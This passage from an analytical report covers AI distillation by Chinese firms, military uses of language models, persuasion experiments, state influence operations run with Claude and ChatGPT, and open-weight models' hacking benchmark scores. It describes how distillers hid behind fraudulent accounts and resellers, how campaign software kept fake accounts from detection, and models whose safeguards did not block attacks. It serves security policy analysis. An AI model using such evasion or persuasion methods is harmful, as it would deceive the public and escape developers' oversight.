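The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of individual companies, and said that some American user agreements contain unfair terms, including broad geographical restrictions. In its view, the United States wants to keep a monopoly on computing power and suppress competition. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, and offered to discuss AI risks on equal terms.

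Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot denies building its Kimi K3 model by distillation and credits its own innovations. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the dispute has let Washington carry its domestic agenda into diplomacy, citing a cable that told American diplomats worldwide to raise the issue.

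The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, and American companies do it every day. The comparison with Chinese open-weight models is weaker, because their developers invite people to download them, while OpenAI forbids customers to build competing models from its outputs and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Still, breaking a company's terms is very different from espionage. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, considers the terms practically unenforceable, since distillation copies what a model does and copyright protects only how something is expressed.

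The ministry's statement doesn't address the allegation of fraudulent accounts. Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry and the PLA about the military papers, and neither responded.

### Catching up, military use or both

The evidence looks different once we ask what each Chinese organisation was trying to achieve.

| Evidence | American model | Does it help China catch up in AI? | Does it serve the military or security services? |
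|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's 13 million exchanges | Claude | Yes, and the timing fits its product plans | No known link |
| Unit 96941's code summaries | GPT-3.5 | No | Yes, on closed military networks |
| North University of China's text sorter | Claude 3 Haiku | No | Perhaps, for monitoring social media |
| Drone and target-recognition models | None named | No | Yes, but with no known American contribution |
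| DeepSeek models in PLA tenders | Several, if the US agencies are right | Yes | Yes |

Chinese companies trying to catch up account for most of the distillation. It reduces the computing they need, which is in shorter supply in China. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. The military projects are much more limited, and a tool that summarises code does nothing to close the gap between the two countries' best models.

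As part of its campaign, DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that its own models could steer conversations away from those subjects. Chinese censorship requires any company that sells a chatbot in China to do something similar. The requests therefore served the state's interests, but a company that only wanted customers would have made them too.

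The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Reuters found DeepSeek models mentioned in a dozen tenders from PLA organisations in 2025, according to an October 2025 report carried by BusinessWorld. Norinco, a state-owned weapons maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that runs on a DeepSeek model, and according to The Decoder's *Reuters*, researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds. A State Department spokesman said DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. But Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, as Taipei Times (2025) notes, and tportal's *Kina razvija brutalno oružje* adds that nobody had confirmed whether the patents led to working systems.

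If DeepSeek was distilling American models from late 2024, as the agencies allege, the DeepSeek models the PLA wanted in 2025 may have some capabilities copied from the American ones. In that case, the same distillation helped DeepSeek compete and gave the PLA a better tool. But no one has traced a particular military ability to a particular American model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the PLA could have adopted its models without any arrangement with the company.

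The NSA treats military gains as a nearly automatic result of distillation. In a summary reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, it says that distillation helps Chinese models close the gap with American ones, and that their progress consequently improves China's military and cyberattack capabilities. This is plausible as a general tendency, but by this reasoning every commercial improvement is also a military one, which leaves no way to distinguish the improvements an army would actually use.

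### What protecting the weights would have done

Even perfect security for model weights would not have stopped any of the projects in this section, because the distillers needed only accounts. Stopping them requires identity checks, better detection of coordinated requests, and cooperation from the cloud companies and resellers that pass requests along.

Even large distillation campaigns are difficult to detect. Anthropic's figures work out to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Lawfare lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the people who pay for such services in China. A military team that needs a few thousand code summaries could easily go unnoticed among these customers.

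The agencies suggest that companies secretly give slightly altered answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

The papers are still relevant to weights because they show which features military researchers value. Unit 96941 wanted a model it could run on its own network with classified material, and the drone researchers wanted one that works without a connection. A rented model offers neither feature, but stolen weights would provide the first immediately and could help a state build a model with the second.

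In one case, Chinese military researchers also worked directly with American weights. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, by Pomfret and Pang, described a 2024 paper on ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Its makers, some of them from the Academy of Military Sciences, started from an early version of Llama, which Meta had published, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibit military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them. A developer whose weights were stolen would be in nearly the same position.

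ChatBIT may not have been very capable. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. The paper didn't say whether anyone had put the tool into service. ChatBIT and Unit 96941's model show that Chinese military researchers want the abilities of American models on machines they control, but not that they need a stolen frontier model to get them, especially now that Chinese open-weight models are far better than GPT-3.5.

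### Can outsiders tell the motives apart?

A developer can learn a lot about distillers from the requests they send to its model. MiniMax's requests were about programming, and their timing matched its public product plans. If a thief copies the weights instead, the developer has no requests to study. It can also infer little about the thief's intentions from what was stolen, because the same file contains the model's abilities in programming, biology and persuasion.

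Before a theft, the best clue to the thief's purpose is who the thief is. If North Korea tries to steal a model, it probably isn't hoping to overtake OpenAI. This clue is much weaker for China, which has both AI companies that want to catch up and armed forces that adopt those companies' models. Even knowing which organisation carried out the theft might not help. In written testimony to the House China committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood said that Chinese methods of taking American AI could escalate to include substantial support from the country's security services. If he is right, an intelligence agency might steal a model for a company, and the army might later acquire it in a commercial product.

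The other files stolen along with a model could give a slight indication of what the thief plans to do with it. Training code, experimental results and internal research notes would help someone build the next model but aren't needed to attack a power company. However, a careful thief would take everything within reach and decide later how to use it.

A theft should eventually leave traces, whatever the motive. A Chinese company might release a model that had improved surprisingly fast, or victims might notice attacks that no known model could have carried out. Neither sign would prove much. Rapid improvement could also come from distillation or good research, and Moonshot and the US government already disagree about which of these explains Kimi K3. An attack may not reveal which model the attackers used, because they can switch between models.

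A government's motive for stealing a model can also change. It might steal one to help its researchers, then give it to its hackers two years later when relations with the United States get worse.

A developer should decide how well to protect a model based on which states could steal it and what damage they could do with it, because there is better evidence on both questions than on why a particular state would want the model. Motive matters more in responding to a theft, since warning power companies and hospitals helps against an attack but does nothing to preserve a technological lead. A developer that discovers a theft should give the warning anyway, because attacks may start before it learns what the thief wanted.

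## AI persuasion and state influence campaigns

After a theft, knowing whom to warn would be harder for propaganda than for hacking, because the target may be a whole population. Governments have long tried to sway foreign publics with radio stations, front organisations and, more recently, fake social media accounts. A language model can write for all of these. It can also hold a separate conversation with each person in the audience, which no government has enough staff to do for a whole country.

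### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether AI models are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. The researchers, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or AISI, recruited 6,923 people online as listeners.

In the first three experiments, each listener rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. The listener then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured every shift in opinion against that group.

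| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
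| AI models | 6 | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

AI was more persuasive than every group of human debaters, even though the debaters chose the topics and the best persuaders in all but the first group could win up to £1,000. Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

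The models seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were bad at noticing which claims were false.

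In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Listeners from the fourth experiment got another £1 to share, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. So a government that wanted to influence an election would do better to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, or to keep them going, though the experiments didn't test whether repeated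 conversations would sustain the effect.

### What a paid conversation leaves out

The listeners had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. At that rate, 14 minutes of a listener's attention costs £2.80. Six model replies of 294 words each come to roughly 2,400 tokens, which would cost about one US cent at the price RAND estimated in 2024. For ten million conversations, the writing would cost about $120,000 and the attention £28 million. A government running a secret campaign would need a way to get its targets' attention other than paying them by the hour.

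It is hard to get strangers to sit through a conversation with an AI. Someone who gets a political message from an unknown number can delete it, and the messaging company can block the sender. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. If a campaign got 1 percent of a population to sit through a conversation like the ones in the experiments, it would move average opinion by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points several months later.

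Outside experiments, people also hear opposing views. A voter who has just talked to a foreign government's chatbot may then watch the news or argue with a relative. Friends also have an advantage that the experiments excluded, because all the persuaders were strangers. But knowing that a message came from AI may not make people suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

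### Campaigns that used language models

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company founded in 2010 by an institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers said the company had run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan and had worked with senior intelligence, party and military figures (Defense One, 2025). No one has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls GoLaxy. According to SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign*, the company used systems such as DeepSeek to create fake profiles, map social networks and spread messages that suit Beijing.

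Brett Benson, one of the researchers, said in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) that people had expected cost, scale and labour to limit propaganda, but that GoLaxy showed "those limits no longer apply". He and his colleague Brett Goldstein argued in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that earlier foreign campaigns probably had little impact, and that generative AI had changed this. Axios reported more cautiously in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that GoLaxy "seems to be using" generative AI to build its operations. GoLaxy's internal documents are good evidence of what it was trying to build, but not of whether it changed anyone's mind in Taiwan.

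Anthropic's September 2026 threat report has better evidence on reach. It describes nine influence operations that used Claude and rates them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. It does not measure whether anyone believed the content.

| Operation | What its operators used Claude for | How the content reached people | Category |
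|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-directed operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | FM radio, Telegram, local news outlets | Four |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, fake personas, posts in several languages | Iranian messaging apps and global social media | Three |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports in the name of a copied charity, testimony for the UN | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
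| French advertising agency with unknown clients | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | The sites and fake accounts on X | Two |

The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the agency. The Central African operation reached more people because it had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017. Across its cases, Anthropic found that most content attracted little or no genuine engagement and that operations using state media had the widest reach.

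Anthropic's figures probably understate what these operations could have achieved, because the company shut some of them down before they had built an audience. Anthropic can often see a campaign while its operators are still planning it, which is earlier than a social media company can. A campaign that ran on stolen weights would have had more time to build an audience, because Anthropic could not have cut off its access to the model.

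Two cases in the report come closer to the private conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. In one, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to talk politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. In the other, someone who didn't know Arabic used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, writing in the local dialect and offering money. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this person was a contractor for Chinese state security. Both operations needed something besides good arguments, an activist's reputation in the first case and payment in the second.

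OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes similar activity by accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts against the construction of American data centres. The company's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), notes that the groups behind such activity usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

### Writing is the cheap part

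These cases suggest that a model removes only one of the limits Benson mentioned. It replaces writers and translators, but the campaign still needs accounts that look real and an audience that trusts them. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. Anthropic reports that the Turkish company's software made each account behave normally for a while before the campaign used it, then regularly renewed its cookies and internet addresses to avoid detection. Claude helped write that software, so AI also lowers the cost of running fake accounts, but platforms can still delete them.

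The state might not need a frontier model for the writing either. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, which tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models can be trained to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones. If that holds outside the experiments, a government can download a model, train it to persuade and run it where no developer can monitor its use.

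AI beat the debaters by producing many claims quickly, which doesn't require the best model. Frontier models are often more accurate than small ones, but accuracy matters less to a propagandist whose audience can't tell true claims from false ones. Accuracy still has some value, because journalists may expose a campaign that tells obvious lies.

A stolen frontier model would probably help an influence campaign most in languages and dialects that smaller models handle badly, and in long conversations where a mistake could expose the operation. It would also write better software for managing accounts. If the thief trained it to persuade, it might do so better than both the ordinary version and a small model with the same training. None of the experiments here compared a frontier model trained that way with the best open-weight model.

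Records of which conversations changed people's minds may also be worth protecting, because they could help someone train a persuasive model. Partly for this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations from AISI's data and kept the rest private. A state that wants a persuasive model may have more use for those records than for frontier weights. It could also collect its own records by paying people to chat, as the researchers did.

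### How developers' policies treat persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed the category in April 2025, saying in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

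Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now leave persuasion to society and regulators, or cover it in its other guidelines. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, the lesser status it gives to risks it is still studying.

Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it as a systemic risk that includes influence operations and election interference. It is the only risk on the list without severity levels. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

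Monitoring use is a reasonable way to deal with customers, since the harm depends on what they do with the text, but OpenAI can't monitor stolen weights. It has no threshold for persuasion, so a model's persuasive ability can't trigger better protection for its weights. A model may still get that protection if it is also good at hacking or biology. OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change this.

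Google DeepMind has a threshold for models' persuasive ability. A model crosses it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm would be likely to result. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported the threshold's introduction in September 2025. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still labels it exploratory.

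The experiments show that this threshold is hard to apply. The models Hackenburg and colleagues tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, systematically changed people's beliefs. But a change of opinion that mostly fades within months is not severe harm, and neither is a 21-pence donation to charity. To judge whether a model meets the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to estimate what a hostile campaign could do with it, which no experiment has measured.

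In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described its own manipulation study, which randomly assigned people to talk to a model told to steer them, talk to a model without that instruction, or use no AI. The company measures both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. Only the first measure matters if a model is stolen, because the thief decides what the model attempts.

For models that cross the threshold, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", the same level as for its weapons and cyber thresholds. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind gives two reasons for not going higher: manipulation does harm relatively slowly, and society can defend itself. The first reason is weak just before an election. A forged scandal or a million private conversations could affect the vote before anyone had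 time to respond, and few countries rerun an election because voters were misled.

Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving persuasion out. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the company acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said it didn't yet understand this ability well enough to include it in its commitments. That reason is now weaker in one respect, because thousands of people have taken part in persuasion experiments, far more than in Anthropic's own exercises on biological weapons. But those experiments used controlled conversations, and what happens in a real campaign is still poorly understood.

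### Private persuasion on a national scale

A government could use a stolen model to befriend ten million voters in a neighbouring country. Each voter would seem to be chatting with someone local who remembers last week's conversation. The conversations would be private, so researchers couldn't search for identical posts, and no developer would see them either. If each conversation were as long as those in the experiments, holding ten million in a month would require the model to write only about 9,000 tokens a second. The attack on 1,000 small companies considered earlier would need more than a hundred times that rate.

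This is the best case for protecting persuasive models against intelligence services, because it doesn't depend on the government catching up in AI, and defenders can't repair a population's opinions the way they repair software. Distribution might also be easier for a state than for a French advertising agency, because a government may control a popular messaging app or could offer a free chatbot that people choose to use. A frontier model would be an advantage for the chatbot, because a better one attracts more users. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever controls the best systems could tilt public debate by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

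However, the government could do almost everything in this scenario with a model it already has. GoLaxy reportedly used DeepSeek, and a state can run an open-weight model just as privately as a stolen one. The neighbouring country would face nearly the same campaign even if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had perfect security. Its best defences would be news sources that voters already trust, tighter checks on new accounts and quick exposure of foreign networks.

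Persuasion is therefore a poor reason, by itself, to pay for protection at SL4 or above. Biological weapons and hacking are stronger reasons, because a stolen model might replace one of a few hundred weapons specialists, and the newest models find software flaws that older ones miss. Persuasion would become a much stronger reason if frontier models proved far better than open-weight ones at keeping people's trust over many conversations. Researchers could test this by having one model of each kind talk to similar groups of volunteers every week for several months, then checking whose opinions had changed a year later.

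## Kimi K3 and what a state can get without stealing

Open-weight models weaken the case for guarding persuasive AI against foreign governments, and they may also weaken the case for guarding AI that helps with hacking. If a state can download a model almost as good as the best closed one, or build its own, stealing the closed one adds little. Even perfect security at OpenAI and Anthropic would then leave the state's hackers about as dangerous as they would otherwise be. This is the most serious objection to treating the prevention of state weaponization as a separate goal.

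In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI strengthened the objection by releasing Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot soon published the weights for anyone to download. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. If those scores reflected K3's hacking ability, a state would have had little reason to steal either model.

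### The British and American tests

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability within a week of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The table's American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

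| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 attempts | Not reported | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

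ExploitBench gives a model partial credit for making the browser code crash, then for reading and changing memory it shouldn't be able to reach, then for taking control of what the program does next. The last stage is running code of the attacker's choice, which is necessary to take over a machine. K3 never reached that stage, so all of its 32 percent score came from the earlier ones.

A novice can do little with a partial exploit, but a state's hackers might be able to finish it. For them, K3 may therefore be a better substitute for a stolen model than its score of zero out of 41 suggests. The institutes tested the models working alone, so the results don't show how much K3 would help an expert.

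The testers ran the American models with some of the safeguards switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers don't get the models in that form. But a thief could get them that way, so the comparison is a good one for estimating what a theft would add. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts on The Last Ones is also weak evidence, because K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

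Even so, the institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. AISI had said much the same about Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic was withholding that model from general release. Less than four months later, anyone could download a model that could do the same, though less reliably.

### How far behind are the free models?

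AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the delay for two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It matches each one with closed models that did about as well, then compares release dates. By this measure, the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

The lower end of the range comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best model at hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven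 months.

AISI warns that its estimate covers only hacking. So neither a government interested in biological weapons nor anyone trying to stop it can assume that an open-weight model will match Mythos 5 in that field in half a year. AISI also doesn't claim that open-weight models will repeat the sudden improvement it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A later estimate is similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines several hacking benchmarks into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the index.

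Moonshot has since narrowed the gap further. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights on 5 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after the initial stage. The company said it removed hacking material from the training data to avoid publishing a model that pushed the frontier of hacking ability. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these precautions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that nobody has independently verified the figures.

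The original K3 had scored only 33 on the same test. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that, according to Moonshot, better general programming data had also made the model better at hacking. He concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models for cybersecurity and found that it never refused a question on safety grounds. Moonshot says that Mythos 5 beats K3.1 Pro by only three percentage points on one important benchmark. A gap that small would weaken the case for spending heavily to keep Mythos 5 from foreign hackers.

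### An invented example

An example can help estimate how much a temporary advantage is worth to a thief. The numbers are invented, although the success rates resemble those on The Last Ones. A state steals a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts to break into a network. The best model it could have downloaded succeeds in 1 of 10, but newer downloadable models close the gap evenly over six months. The state makes 100 attempts a month.

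At first the stolen model gives the state 50 more successes per 100 attempts. After six months it gives none, so the average is 25. Over 600 attempts, the theft yields 150 extra successes. The general formula is:

extra successes = ½ × starting gap × months until the gap closes × attempts per month

The table repeats the calculation with different assumptions. In the last row, the free models don't improve for six months, then catch up all at once.

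| How the gap closes | Attempts per month | Successes with the stolen model | Successes with free models | Extra successes from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 6 months | 100 | 360 | 210 | 150 |
| Evenly over 12 months | 100 | 720 | 420 | 300 |
| Evenly over 6 months | 10 | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| All at once after 6 months | 100 | 360 | 60 | 300 |

The state in the first row breaks into 360 networks with the stolen model and would still break into 210 without it. Securing the closed model is well worth doing, but it would prevent only 150 of the break-ins. A state with a tenth of the hardware gets a tenth of the benefit, however good the stolen model is.

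The formula gives every success the same weight, but their value to the attacker varies enormously. Fifteen extra break-ins at small companies would hardly justify an expensive operation against OpenAI, while the same number at cryptocurrency exchanges could bring in many times what the operation cost. A single break-in at a power company in wartime could also be worth many times that cost.

Whether a state can try again also matters. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, nine attempts on the same target have about a 61 percent chance of at least one success, slightly higher than the chance for a single attempt with the stolen model. Retries can be very cheap. At the prices AISI used, a full attempt on The Last Ones cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a state could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

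But real attempts are not independent. A model that gets stuck because it can't do a particular step will probably get stuck there the next time, and each failure gives the target another chance to notice the attack. Stealing a better model helps an attacker most when the free model can't do the job at all, or when the attacker gets only one try.

The example leaves out improvements in defence, which would make both models less successful. It also assumes that the state steals only once. If it stole a new model every six months, the gap would never close.

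### What an average lag hides

K3.1 Pro's results vary widely from one ability to another. The scores below come from Moonshot's own comparison, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a computer's command line | 65.7 | 66.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
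| BioMysteryBench | Biology problems | 80.6 | 81.9 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| ExploitBench | Writing exploits for a browser | 74.7 | 100 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits | 20.7 | 42.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Astra's score on ExploitGym is twice as high, which suggests that a state could still gain from stealing a closed model, although the first two rows alone would make the theft look pointless. K3.1 Pro's 74.7 on ExploitBench is close to what the institutes measured for American models in July, but Moonshot may have run the test differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

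The biology result suggests that the gap in hacking is a poor guide to the gap in biology, as AISI pointed out. It doesn't settle whether theft would help a weapons programme, because a benchmark of biology problems doesn't test whether a model can replace a scarce weapons specialist, and the closed models' safeguards may have lowered their scores.

Tests that are too easy can also hide a gap. When two models score near the maximum, their scores don't show how much better one of them is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says this happened with early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Harder tests, including ExploitBench, later showed that Mythos was much better at writing exploits.

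An attack that one generation of models never completes can succeed every time with the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took it over.

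A state with only a free model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level could attack a network like this repeatedly and fail every time. The free model might be only a few months behind the stolen one, but until a free model caught up, each attempt with the stolen model would give the state a success it could not otherwise have had. AISI has not reported how any open-weight model does on Zero Energy.

The test still falls well short of a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its limitations, including a misconfigured router that gave the models more access than AISI intended. The network ran automated security software but had no staff to respond to alarms, and one of Windows' main protections for login details was turned off. Peter Haigh of the NCSC called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any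 well-defended organisation.

### When a few months are enough

In the invented example, the state breaks into 60 networks in the first month with the stolen model, compared with about 14 using free ones. Three-quarters of the stolen model's total benefit comes in the first three months.

A state that expects a war this spring may not care that a free model will be just as good by autumn. But the theft is hard to time. Breaking into an AI company may take many months, and if a state succeeds a year before the crisis, everyone else could have caught up by the time the crisis comes. The state would still have any backdoors it had planted in networks while the stolen model was ahead.

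AISI describes the lag between closed and free models as preparation time, in which organisations with access to closed models can fix their systems before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A theft removes that time for the thief's targets. It does more damage than the example suggests if they would have used the time to install updates, but if they would have done nothing, they would have been vulnerable to attackers using the free model a few months later anyway.

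### Models that nobody has released

AISI measures the lag between release dates, but a thief can take a model as soon as it exists. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and free models take another six months to catch up. A state that steals the model on the first day has an advantage for nine months instead of six. With the example's other numbers unchanged, it gets 225 extra successes instead of 150. The number would probably be higher, since the free models would also start further behind.

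The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are the real risk to American interests because China could use them to find zero-days and strengthen its operations against American infrastructure. It also warns about faster Chinese AI research and cheaper commercial products, which are reasons to deny China a lead. The piece predates K3 and was written when experts thought China was 7 to 10 months behind.

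Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only one chance to steal a model, because AI companies would tighten their security after a theft, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many. A state that expected only one chance would do best to wait for a model far ahead of anything it could download.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this argument. An unreleased model may be unfinished and less reliable than the version eventually released. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so China's best model may be ahead of anything Moonshot has published. The gap between the two countries' internal models could be about the same as the gap between their public ones, but outsiders can't measure the internal gap.

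That second reason doesn't apply to a state with no frontier developer of its own. Its only alternative to a stolen internal model is whatever other countries have released. A theft would therefore be most valuable in the months before release, so developers should test for dangerous abilities during training and raise security as soon as those abilities appear, rather than wait until launch to protect a model properly.

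The Cipher Brief recommends that American officials learn what companies' internal models can do and share classified warnings about attempts to steal them. Otherwise, it says, Chinese hackers could know more about these models than American leaders do.

### China and states with weaker AI industries

The objection applies best to China. Its companies build models close to the frontier, and its government may be able to get versions that Moonshot and others don't publish, such as the version of K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5 percent, if Moonshot kept it. Chinese models are still behind American ones, though. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown this over the past year, even as people in Washington kept saying China was catching up.

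Russia, Iran and North Korea all have experienced state hackers but no known AI developer near the frontier. They can download K3.1 Pro as easily as anyone else, so they are in a better position than their AI industries suggest. But they depend on what other countries choose to publish, and a stolen American model would be a bigger improvement for them than for China.

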